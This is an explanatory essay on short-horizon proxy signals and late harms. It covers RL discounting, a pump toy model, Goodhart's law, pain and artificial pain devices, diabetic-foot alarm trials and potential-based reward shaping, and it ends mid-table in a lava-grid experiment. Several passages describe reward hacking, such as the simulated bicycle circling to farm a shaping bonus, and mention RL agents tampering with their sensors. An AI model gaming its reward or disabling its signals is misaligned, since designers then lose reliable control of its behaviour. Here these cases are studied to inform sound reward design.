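# Short-horizon proxy signals as safeguards against long-run harm

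## Late harms, early signals and the basic terms

A late harm is damage that becomes visible long after the actions that cause it. A short-horizon signal is a reward, penalty, measurement or alarm available soon after an action. In many settings where late harms matter, people, organisations and machine-learning systems use short-horizon signals to guide their decisions because the alternative is to wait for the harm. For example, a doctor checks a patient's blood pressure years before a stroke might occur, and a website owner looks at this week's clicks long before finding out how many users leave next year.

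Many of these signals are proxies, quantities that someone measures or optimises in place of the true outcome, the long-run result the designer cares about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does damage, lists some everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. Each has some value but leaves something out, and sometimes the harm builds up in the part left out.

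Steering by the true outcome alone rarely works, though it would be simpler. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains why, using the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions over many years and at the end learn one bit of information. They can't tell from it whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget, the city they chose for the headquarters, or a new regulation. Working out which earlier decisions deserve the credit or blame for a late result is called the credit-assignment problem. Running many firms and letting the bad ones fail can solve it by brute force, but that is slow and very expensive, and it needs survivors that can copy themselves, which firms mostly can't. So most systems have two levels: a slow test that is always right, such as death or bankruptcy, and a fast inner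 signal that may be wrong.

### A pump that breaks on the tenth hard day

A pump earns 5 a day when its operator runs it hard and 4 when he runs it gently. The tenth hard day breaks it, at a cost of 30. The pump has no wear gauge, so the operator can't tell the tenth morning from the first.

Running the pump hard for ten days earns 50 and loses 30, for a net of 20. Running it gently for ten days earns 40. But an operator who looks only one day ahead compares earning 5 that day with earning 4, and runs the pump hard every day until it breaks.

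Suppose the owner charges the operator for each hard day. A natural figure is 3, the repair bill spread over the ten hard days that cause it. A hard day then nets him 2, less than the 4 he nets from a gentle day, so he switches to gentle running and the pump survives. With a charge of 0.5, a hard day still nets 4.5, so he keeps running hard. Any charge above 1 is enough to make him switch, because a hard day earns him 1 more than a gentle day before the charge.

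The charge of 3 can also deter hard running when it would do no harm. If the owner needs the pump for only nine days, it won't break down, and hard running would bring 45 while gentle running would bring 36. By wrongly deterring hard running, the charge loses the owner 9. Even over ten days the charge is crude, because nine hard days and one gentle day would bring 49. To get the 49, though, someone has to know when the pump breaks and keep count.

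### Reward, policy, return and discounting

Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, has exact terms for all this. The definitions here follow Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their RL textbook. At each step an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is always a single number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions; formally, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually discounted:

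G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". The pump operator is myopic in this sense. Myopia does no harm in a task where each action affects only the next reward, but it can do harm when an action also changes which rewards are available later. Similarly, myopic optimisation is training that credits an action only for immediate or near-term reward.

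A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. A state's value can be higher or lower than its immediate reward. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent wanders at random over a small grid and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one cell gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is only 8.8 (at γ = 0.9) because the agent lands near an edge and will probably bump into it. Leaving another cell gives a reward of 5, and that cell's value is 5.3 because the agent lands somewhere better.

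Discounting can keep returns finite in a task without an end, where the plain sum of rewards can be infinite. A reward of 1 at every step, for example, has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. But discounting can also hide a late harm. Over ten days at a daily factor of 0.9, running the pump gently returns about 26.1 and running it hard returns about 20.9. Changing only the factor, to 0.7, reverses the order, with hard running returning about 15.0 and gentle running about 13.0. The repair bill of 30 falls on the tenth day, and a factor of 0.7 reduces its value on the first day to about 1.2. Hard running has the higher return when the factor is below about 0.81.

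Discount factors much closer to 1 have the same effect over longer delays. At 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight, so it must be about 23,000 times as large as a present gain to balance it. At 0.999, it keeps about 37%. A designer who picks 0.99 for mathematical convenience is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much the distant future counts.

Discounting also shrinks a harm when the agent only postpones it. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that has to balance a pole, with a reward of −1 whenever the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The later the pole falls, the better the return, which suits a task where the goal is to keep the pole up. But even when a harm is inevitable, a discounting agent will give up some reward to delay it, because delay improves the return just as partly preventing the harm would.

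### The ideal one-step signal

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still act perfectly, provided that someone hands it the right number.

Write v\*(s) for the optimal value of state s, the largest expected return that any policy can achieve from there. Now suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The return splits into two parts: r, and γ times the return from s′ onward. What is the most that the second part can be? The answer comes from the principle of optimality in Bellman's *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954): whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state it led to. So the best expected continuation from s′ is v\*(s′), and the best expected total after action a is

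q\*(s, a) = the expected value of r + γv\*(s′)

An agent that picks the action with the highest q\* in every state achieves v\*. It can look just one step ahead without losing any return, because v\* already includes the value of every later consequence. In Sutton and Barto's words, the long-term return becomes "locally and immediately available for each state".

The pump has nine safe hard days. Running it hard today uses one up, which matters only if the operator could have used it later. Without discounting, today's hard running therefore costs 1 in future earnings if at least as many days remain after today as there were safe hard days left this morning, and nothing otherwise. The ideal charge is 1 on the first of ten mornings and 0 on the first of nine. At a charge of exactly 1 the operator is indifferent, because the one gentle day can fall anywhere in the ten. Once the safe days have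 run out, the next hard day incurs the repair bill itself, so no extra charge is needed. The owner's charge of 3 was too high, and the charge of 0.5 was too low for the ten-day case.

Every practical short-horizon signal is in this sense an estimate of q\*, or of the part of it that the immediate reward leaves out. It is only an estimate because computing q\* exactly requires three conditions that, according to Sutton and Barto, seldom hold together. The designer must know accurately how actions lead to new states and rewards. The designer must also have enough computing power. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years. Finally, the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future, which they call the Markov property. The pump without a gauge lacks this property, because two mornings that look identical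 can end in a day's earnings or a wreck.

Their recycling robot example shows how a gauge helps. The robot collects empty cans for a reward of 1 each, and it can tell whether its battery is high or low. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. On a low battery it can search, wait for people to bring cans, or go home to recharge, which earns nothing. With γ at 0, the robot never recharges, because even waiting brings in some cans. When γ is above 0, the discounted value of the next state also counts, so recharging scores γv\*(high), which can easily beat both alternatives.

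Learned estimates of value are also more accurate in some states than in others. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by RL, played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto think it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all positions, mostly ones that never come up between experts. Those errors are harmless in backgammon, but they are more worrying when the rare states lead to a late harm, because the learner has had little chance to correct its estimates for those states.

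### Five kinds of signal

An alarm changes what the agent knows but not its rewards. For example, the pump could have a light that comes on after the ninth hard day. If the operator knows what the light means, then even if he looks only one day ahead, he sees on the tenth morning that running the pump hard would lose 25 and running it gently would gain 4, so he runs it gently. The ten days bring 49, and if the owner needs only nine days, the light does not reduce the total. This is as good as the ideal signal, but it works only if someone can detect the wear before the pump breaks and the operator heeds the light.

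A penalty makes an action or a state less rewarding for the agent. Examples are the owner's charge and the small negative reward that Sutton and Barto suggest giving a robot arm whenever its motion is jerky. A penalty works even if the agent knows nothing, but its effectiveness depends on its size.

A progress bonus rewards apparent steps toward the goal, a practice RL researchers call reward shaping. Sutton and Barto warn against it, noting that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them even if it loses the game. They would reward only the win and put any knowledge about good play into the program's initial policy or initial value function. That advice is a little too strict, because a theorem on shaping shows that a class of bonuses leaves the best policy unchanged.

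An early measurement stands in for an outcome that is not yet known. For example, the owner might compare two lubricants by how much the pump vibrates after three days, and buy the one with the lower reading. This comparison doesn't require rewarding the operator. The owner picks the wrong lubricant if the one with the lower reading isn't the one that makes pumps last longer.

A constraint is a limit that behaviour must satisfy and that the agent may not trade against reward, such as "no more than nine hard days per pump". A penalty can lead to a different result. Suppose the earnings from a hard day rise from 5 to 8. After the charge of 3, a hard day still earns 5, compared with 4 for a gentle day, so the operator runs the pump hard every day and breaks it, for a net 50 over ten days. Under the constraint, he runs it hard for nine days and gently for one, which earns 76.

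The same reading can serve in several of these roles. For example, a vibration sensor's reading can be used to switch on a light, set a charge, choose between lubricants or trigger a shutdown, and it can fail in different ways in each case.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the true outcome once someone optimises it. Neth gives the popular wording as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was an adviser at the Bank of England in 1975.

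Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997) that around 1970 the Bank of England asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates predicted the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms held. His statistics suggested a fairly stable relation, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank preferred the broad measure and used his results as one argument for abolishing direct controls on lending, since if the relation was stable, interest rates alone could limit the amount of money.

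The new regime began in 1971, and within a couple of years broad money was growing far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it, which increased the measured money supply.

His critics argued instead that monetary policy had been too lax. Two comparisons favour Goodhart. The relation for M1, which was not the Bank's main measure, stayed stable through the same period. Goodhart also observed that in most developed countries the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Most readers will find the paper in its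 later printing, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

In his 1997 wording, once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". His own case doesn't support a claim that strong. Broad money surged and later fell, each time ahead of inflation, so most British monetarists became more convinced that broad money was the thing to watch. The measure had lost its old relation to incomes and interest rates but apparently still gave warning of inflation.

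Neth also says that maximising a proxy harms the true outcome only in some cases. He uses "proxy failure" for cases where the true outcome eventually falls as someone maximises the proxy, as when a department counts publications and its members publish many variations of one paper. He also constructs cases where the proxy and the true outcome reach their maximum together. Formal results on proxies under optimisation partly distinguish the two kinds of case. The related term in machine learning is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

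### Three questions for every case

The pump's owner estimates the link between the signal and the late harm himself, and he must have broken a few pumps to know about the tenth day. In other cases the estimate may come from evolution, a drug regulator, a team of experimenters or another trained model. Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other. The owner loses 1 over the ten-day period if he sets his ceiling at eight hard days, but 29 if he sets it at ten.

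Someone who optimises a signal may improve it without reducing the harm it is meant to predict. If the pump's owner charges by vibration, the operator may run the pump more gently, or may put the sensor on a rubber mount. The rubber mount improves the readings, but the pump still breaks. The past correlation between vibration and wear is unreliable here because it comes from a time when nobody had a reason to tamper with the mount.

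The question of whether an agent can ignore or disable the signal hardly arises in the formal theory. Sutton and Barto define the computation of reward as outside the agent, because it sets the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Real agents can often do either. For example, an operator whose pay depends on output can keep running the pump with the warning light on, or remove the bulb.

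## Pain, and alarms for people who cannot feel it

Pain is a short-horizon signal that the body makes for itself. It stops people from holding on to hot pans, and it also prevents damage too small to notice on any one occasion. According to Christianity Today's *That Hurts* (2008), nerve sensors make people blink several times a minute, which keeps their eyes moist, and prompt them to shift posture before staying in one position hurts them. A person who can't feel the pressure of a mattress gets bedsores. One step in a tight shoe does nothing, but several thousand steps on the same spot can open a wound, and an infected wound can lead to the loss of the foot.

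### Life without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. If they also can't sweat, it is called congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA). *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* reviews 178 earlier cases of CIPA. About 63% of these patients had broken bones or deformed joints, and 24% had repeated infections, such as bone infections.

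Individual cases show how the damage builds up. Ford and Wilkins describe a boy of five and a half who came to hospital with a large swelling on his foot. An X-ray showed a broken bone with a lot of new bone already grown around the break. A large rock had fallen on the foot several months earlier, and he had gone on running and playing as before. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a woman of 37 who had broken bones in her legs several times. She came in with a limp and painless swellings, and eventually received an artificial hip.

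Some of the harm in CIPA has causes other than the missing pain. Children with CIPA can't sweat, so they overheat, and the fevers can kill them. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* puts mortality before the age of three at nearly 20%, though survival has since improved. Many patients also have an intellectual disability, which could make accidents more likely, so it helps to look at people whose development is otherwise normal. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a boy with normal comprehension who at 15 months was burned on his face, neck and body by hot liquid, apparently without pain. He later fractured his skull several times, also without pain.

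People with a partial sense of pain seem to fare better than those who feel none, but worse than those with normal pain. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* mentions the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly. They have broken bones and scars but avoid the worst injuries. It also mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with different mutations, who regularly burns or cuts herself doing housework and left a damaged hip until it was almost too late to treat. These are only a few cases, but they are what one would expect if pain itself protects people from injury.

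Some of the injuries are deliberate. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on two siblings, attributes many of these patients' wounds to curiosity. A child who feels no pain may cut a finger because it is interesting.

Other people lose the ability to feel pain later in life. Leprosy, a bacterial infection, destroys nerves, and doctors used to believe that it also made the flesh rot. Papagiannis's *Paul Brand and the myth of rotting flesh* recounts how Brand, a surgeon working in India, came to doubt this. Drugs had cured his patients of the infection, but they were still getting new deformities. He saw them walk on open wounds and put their hands into live coals without flinching. So he asked a group of young patients to inspect their numb limbs regularly and account for every new injury. They traced the injuries to splinters, tight shoes, hot stoves and rats that bit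 them while they slept. Once they began treating each wound as soon as they found it, new deformities almost stopped. There was no control group, but the result is hard to explain if leprosy rots flesh, because inspecting a hand doesn't affect the disease.

Diabetes can also destroy the nerves in the feet, a condition called diabetic neuropathy. The typical injury is an ulcer, an open sore that often comes back after healing. Brand moved to the leprosy hospital at Carville, Louisiana, in 1966, and the International Leprosy Association notes that he later used similar techniques for people with diabetes.

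### Brand's artificial pain

Inspection finds a wound only after it has formed. In the 1960s, several engineers tried to warn patients earlier. *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric, 1969) describes a device that turned finger pressure into sound. When the wearer pressed on something, the electrical resistance of a flexible, mercury-filled sensor changed. This altered the frequency of an electronic oscillator, so the wearer heard a tone whose pitch depended on how hard the finger was pressing.

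Brand wanted a complete substitute for pain, a project he describes in *Pain The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993). His team put pressure and heat sensors into gloves and socks for people with leprosy or diabetes. At first the system warned patients with sounds through a hearing aid, or with lights. *where is god when it hurts part two* (2009), a blog summary of a book by Brand's co-author Philip Yancey, gives the example of someone turning a screwdriver too hard. Patients heard the warning, knew it meant harm, and kept turning to finish the job.

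Brand then tried electric shocks, applied where the patient could still feel them. The shocks made people let go, but he saw patients switch the system off before doing something dangerous and switch it on again afterwards. He eventually gave up. The equipment was expensive and often broke down, but he thought the most serious problem was that patients still controlled it.

The pump's warning light was enough because it came on when one more hard day would break the pump. Patients ignored Brand's tone because the harm might still be weeks away, while the benefit of a tight screw was immediate. If the pump's light came on after the first hard day, to warn of wear, the operator would ignore it too. The shock worked because it penalized patients at the moment of choice. It stopped working once they found the switch, much as RL agents sometimes tamper with their sensors. A screwdriver that slipped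 above a safe force would have been harder to get around, because it would have limited the force however much the patient wanted a tight screw.

Still, this is an anecdote about a prototype, with no count of how many patients ignored the tone or switched off the shocks. The equipment was unreliable, so some of them may have had good reason to distrust it.

Later designers have mostly tried gentler approaches. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) describes a stretchable glove that senses pressure and temperature. The glove also records where pressure concentrates while the wearer cooks or cuts wood, to show where ulcers are likely to form. A leprosy hospital in New Delhi was testing it at the time, but the announcement gives no injury rates.

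### Do people heed a painless alarm?

Randomised trials have tested alarms for diabetic feet, mostly thermometers. Tissue under repeated stress becomes inflamed and warms up before the skin breaks, so patients take the temperature of several spots on each foot every day. If one spot is more than about 2.2°C warmer than the matching spot on the other foot, it counts as a hotspot, and the patient should walk less and contact a nurse.

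Lawrence Lavery, David Armstrong and their colleagues ran three American trials in the 2000s. A larger Dutch trial, DIATEMP, followed a plan published in advance in *The cost-effectiveness and cost-utility of at-home infrared temperature monitoring* (aan de Stegge, Mejaiti and colleagues, 2018). Bus and colleagues reported the trial's results in 2021.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Ulcers with thermometer | Ulcers without |
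|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavery 2004 | 85 | 6 months | 2% | 20%, including fractures |
| Lavery 2007 | 173 | 15 months | 8.5% | 29.3% |
| Armstrong 2007 | 225 | 18 months | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| DIATEMP | 304 | 18 months | 29.1% | 37.3% |

Lavery's 2007 trial also had a third group, who examined their feet with a mirror and kept a log. About 30% of them got ulcers, a rate no better than with usual care. The inspection that had worked well for Brand's patients gave no added benefit here, perhaps because usual care already included advice to look at one's feet.

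The Dutch difference is much smaller than the American ones and could be due to chance. *A pilot study testing the feasibility of skin temperature monitoring*, a European trial with 41 participants, found no difference but was too small to rule one out. *Efficacy of at home monitoring of foot temperature for risk reduction*, a 2022 meta-analysis, pooled all five trials and found that the risk of an ulcer was roughly half as high with a thermometer.

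Adherence is the obvious explanation for the disagreement, and Lavery's 2007 trial seems to support it. Five of the 59 people with thermometers got ulcers, and four of those five hadn't measured as instructed. Of the people who didn't get ulcers, 92% had measured on more than half of the days. This works out to about one ulcer among the 51 people who measured regularly and four among the eight who didn't.

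But an ulcer rate of 50% is well above the 29% in the group without thermometers, and not using a thermometer can't cause an ulcer. With eight people, the difference may be chance. People who skip measurements may also take worse care of their feet in other ways, in which case the comparison makes the thermometer look more effective than it is.

The pilot study is also a problem for the adherence explanation, because its participants measured very regularly and it still found no benefit. The paper suggests that the trial attracted motivated people, and notes that both groups contacted the nurse equally often. In Lavery's trial, 53% of the people with thermometers contacted the nurse about their feet, compared with 31% of the controls. So what people do after a warning may matter more than how often they measure.

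DIATEMP has the most direct evidence on this. In the thermometer group, 83 people found a hotspot. Three of the 24 who then reduced their walking got another ulcer (about 13%), compared with 22 of the 59 who didn't (37%). Most of these people had an alarm that worked and carried on anyway, like the patient with the screwdriver. This comparison isn't randomised either, and the people who cut down may have been more careful overall. Lavery's participants responded better on average. The 38 who found hotspots reduced their walking by a mean of 1,725 steps a day, but the standard deviation was 1,784, so some of them must have changed very little.

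Adherence is only part of the explanation. DIATEMP counted ulcers anywhere on the foot, including places where nobody took a temperature. The thermometer group did have significantly fewer ulcers at or next to the measured spots. Some of the thermometer's failures therefore came from gaps in coverage, which better adherence would not have fixed.

A 2019 trial by Abbott and colleagues tested a faster alarm. People with diabetes and a history of ulcers wore insoles with pressure sensors, and a smartwatch alerted them to take their weight off any spot where the pressure stayed too high. The control group wore the same insoles but got no alerts, which isolated the effect of the alarm. The trial ran for 18 months, and 58 of the 90 people who enrolled finished it.

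The control group had ten ulcers in 8,638 days of follow-up and the alert group had four in 11,835 days, a rate 71% lower. However, some of the controls had more than one ulcer. Six of 26 controls and four of 32 people with alerts got at least one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 40 participants who used the system well, the rate was 86% lower, but that figure has the same weakness as the other adherence comparisons. The result is promising for a small trial that lost a third of its participants. One reason the alerts may have worked is that shifting one's weight takes only a few seconds, whereas responding to a hotspot means walking less for days.

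### The smoke-detector principle

Even in Lavery's 2007 trial, where the thermometer did best, many of its warnings were unnecessary. Of the 59 people with thermometers, 38 found hotspots. Going by the rate in the control group, about 17 of the 59 would have got ulcers without thermometers. So at least 21 of the 38 would probably have been fine if they had ignored the hotspot.

Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who works on the evolution of disease, thinks we should expect this from any good defence, including pain. He calls it the smoke-detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn the toast, because they want one that won't miss a real fire. In symbols, a defence is worth using when

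p × H > C

where p is the probability of harm, H is the cost of the harm, and C is the cost of responding.

In Nesse's example, a thirsty person on the savanna hears a noise behind a rock that could be a monkey or a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and being caught by a lion counts as a loss of 100,000, so it's worth running whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100, a hundred escapes use 10,000 calories and prevent one loss of 100,000 on average, even though 99 of them are from monkeys.

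The inequality assumes that responding prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, p must be twice as high for a response to be worthwhile. Delay has a similar effect on anyone who discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, a harm 100 days away keeps about 37% of its weight, which makes the threshold about 2.7 times as high. So Brand's patients may have fully believed the alarm and still preferred to finish the job. Pain makes that choice less likely because people feel it immediately.

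Some variations in pain fit the inequality quite well. As Christianity Today describes, the body becomes more sensitive around an injury, where another knock would do more damage than usual (a higher H). Soldiers often report no pain from a wound until the battle is over. Stopping to protect a wounded leg during the fighting could get them killed (a higher C).

Chronic pain fits the inequality much less well. *Pain is Weird*, a popular article on pain science, argues that pain is not a reliable or proportionate sign of tissue damage, and that chronic pain usually has several causes at once. False alarms do little harm in Nesse's example because each one is over in minutes. Someone whose back has hurt for ten years has borne C every day, often with no injury that the pain could be preventing. It may be that a system that becomes more sensitive after an injury will sometimes fail to become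 less sensitive again, and that natural selection will do little about this if it mostly happens late in life. That seems plausible to some extent, but it describes a malfunction, which needs a separate explanation because the inequality only explains why healthy people have a lot of unnecessary pain.

This reasoning also risks explaining too much. Unless someone estimates p, H and C separately, any amount of useless pain can look like a worthwhile precaution. Engineers can measure all three for a smoke detector, but they are much harder to measure for a sore back.

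### Why does pain have to hurt?

Nesse's inequality specifies when an alarm should go off, but not why it has to be unpleasant. Branwen's essay tries to explain why. It distinguishes two levels, with natural selection as the slow test and the brain as the fast planner that may be wrong. Selection can't correct a single animal's bad decision, so it has to constrain the planner in advance. According to Branwen, it does this with pain, a constant penalty that depends on the state of the skin, muscles and joints and that the planner can't ignore.

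A thought experiment from a 2005 paper by Morsella, which Branwen discusses, illustrates why the planner shouldn't control pain. In it, a mind enjoys whatever it judged best when it made its plan. It would find running across burning sand pleasant if it planned to reach water on the other side. If the sand were hotter than expected, or there were no water, the runner's feelings couldn't reveal the mistake because they come from the plan, and it might run on happily until it was crippled. Burnt feet that hurt regardless of the plan would give it a reason to reconsider.

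Some medical cases support this. Lobotomy patients, and people who receive morphine after a pain has started, sometimes report that the pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. People with a condition called pain asymbolia also feel pain without minding it, and Branwen says that they maim and kill themselves. They apparently get the information that something is wrong, so they must lack the urge to act on it. Brand's tone also gave people information without an urge.

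Branwen's claim that we can't be allowed to override pain is defensible if it means that people can choose to put up with pain but can't choose for it not to hurt. People go to the gym and get vaccinated despite the pain, and in Branwen's most extreme example someone saws off a trapped hand to survive. *Why it hurts* (Farnsworth and Elwood, 2023) argues that pain exists because of this freedom to act despite it. An organism that always reacts to a situation in the same way needs only a reflex. An organism that compares the likely results of different actions needs something that makes protecting its body a high priority, while still letting it put something more urgent first, such as escaping. Brand's patients could choose for it not to hurt, by flipping a switch, and painkillers give the rest of us a limited version of that option.

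The foot trials are evidence against a stronger claim, that an alarm has to hurt to protect people. A thermometer doesn't hurt and is easy to leave in a drawer, but it seems to have prevented a substantial number of ulcers. Brand's inspection routine was just as easy to skip. Both had advantages over his gloves, because patients checked themselves at a quiet moment rather than in the middle of a job, and they had someone to report to. Branwen's argument looks stronger when the warning conflicts with something people want to do now, as it did for the 59 people in DIATEMP who kept walking. A direct test would compare injuries between a group given a shock they can switch off and a group given one they can't, but an ethics committee seems unlikely to approve it.

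Another problem is that pain is only an estimate of danger, which evolution tuned to the dangers our ancestors faced. Branwen calls it a "ground truth", a description that may fit death but not pain. The bowels and kidneys, for example, are very sensitive to stretching but have no sensors for cutting or burning, which rarely happened to them. An article from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) makes the same point about modern dangers such as electricity, saws and nail guns, which can injure us before any pain warns us. The article suggests that engineers should add "smart pain" to modern machines, such as a car that gives its driver an electric shock, though drivers would presumably try to disable it.

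## Progress bonuses in reinforcement learning

Designers of RL systems add signals that steer an agent towards success more often than signals that, like pain in animals, steer it away from damage. This is because many tasks give no reward until the agent finishes them, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never finish. Adding these signals, known as reward shaping, gives the agent something to learn from sooner, but can also teach it the wrong behavior.

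### A bicycle that rides in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal a kilometre away. A learner that keeps falling over won't reach such a goal by luck, so they rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

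For example, suppose the bonus is 1 for every metre closer to the goal, and the circle has a radius of 30 metres. On half of each lap, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer and earns 60. On the other half, it moves 60 metres away again without a penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 once, so the circling agent has earned more by the end of its seventeenth lap, and it can keep circling to earn more.

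The obvious fix is to charge as much for riding away as for riding closer. This is almost exactly right.

### Why some bonuses cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the exact version. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how good the state is. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus a bonus of

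F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows something about the environment.

To prove that the optimal policy stays the same, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

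The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. (This is why the formula needs the γ. The charge arrives one step later than the payment, so it has a smaller weight.) After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer must set Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end, which makes the first term zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

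A three-cell corridor shows how a potential-based bonus differs from the bicycle's. The agent starts two steps from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. One designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step closer and no penalty for stepping back. Another uses minus the distance to the goal as a potential, so the first step forward adds 1.01 to the reward and stepping back from there subtracts 0.98.

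| Bonus | Return from walking to the goal | Return from pacing between the first two cells for ever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.90 | 0 |
| 1 per step closer | 11.89 | 50.25 |
| Potential-based | 11.90 | 2.00 |

With the potential-based bonus, the agent collects exactly 2 either way, so pacing gets it nothing extra.

The bonus of 1 per step isn't always harmful. If γ is 0.9, walking to the goal returns 10.9 and pacing returns only about 5.3. But the designer can't work this out without the discount factor, the size of the goal reward and the layout of the corridor. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes, for any task, all the changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies. Potential-based bonuses preserve them in every task, so a designer can use them without knowing these details.

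Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) proves that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent with no bonus whose initial value estimates already include Φ. The bonus is therefore equivalent to the informed initial value function that Sutton and Barto recommended instead of shaping. It acts as a first guess, which experience corrects if it is wrong. The best guess is the optimal value function v\*, though a designer who knew v\* wouldn't need to train the agent. With v\* as the potential, the best action in every state scores zero on average and every worse action scores below zero, which is the ideal one-step signal.

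### A harm that the objective leaves out

The theorem is usually helpful because it lets a designer add a bonus as a hint without corrupting the task. But it also means that if the original objective does not account for a late harm, neither does the objective with the bonus.

Suppose the operator of the pump doesn't pay for repairs, so that over ten days he earns 50 by running it hard and 40 by running it gently. The owner tries to discourage hard running with a potential of −3 for every hard day so far, with no discounting. Each of the first nine hard days now reduces his earnings by 3. But the episode ends on the tenth day, when the potential has to be zero, so he gets all 27 back. Running the pump hard still earns him 10 more than running it gently, so he still does it and the pump breaks.

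The owner's original charge of 3 worked because he never refunded it, so it changed which policy was best for the operator, as he intended. But this also means that no theorem rules out a bad result if he sets the charge badly, as he did for the nine-day job. The same is true of any signal that corrects an objective, including a human judge's approval of each step. Such a signal is useful only if it changes the optimum, so it can't come with a guarantee that the optimum stays the same, and someone has to check that the correction is right.

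Discounting causes the same difficulty. If a low discount factor makes hard running the better policy despite the repair bill, a potential-based bonus won't change that, because it adds the same amount to the returns of both policies.

Such a bonus can help when the harm counts in the objective but arrives late. Without a bonus, a learner may need to break many pumps before its value estimates for the first morning reflect the bill on the tenth day. A potential that falls as the pump wears out gives it an earlier signal, and the best policy is still nine hard days and one gentle one. The benefit is faster learning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that, or anything about what the agent does while it is learning.

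### Crossing the lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured what happens during learning. They did 160 training runs, ten for each condition, and registered each experiment's conditions and statistical tests before running it. The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid between opposite corners. A line of lava with a single gap lies in the way, in a new position each time. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0, and reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, depending on speed. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of the grid, either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5. A second map has a wall in place of the lava.

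Some agents got no bonus. Others got a potential-based bonus that used either the straight-line distance to the goal or the length of the shortest path around the lava. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled both potentials to −1 at the start. A last group got the bicycle's kind of bonus, which pays for getting closer in a straight line and charges nothing for moving away. These are the results on the lava map, where "early deaths" is the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps:

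| View | Bonus | Average success over training | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | None | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |
| 7 × 7 | Non-potential | 0% | 0% | 7.7% |
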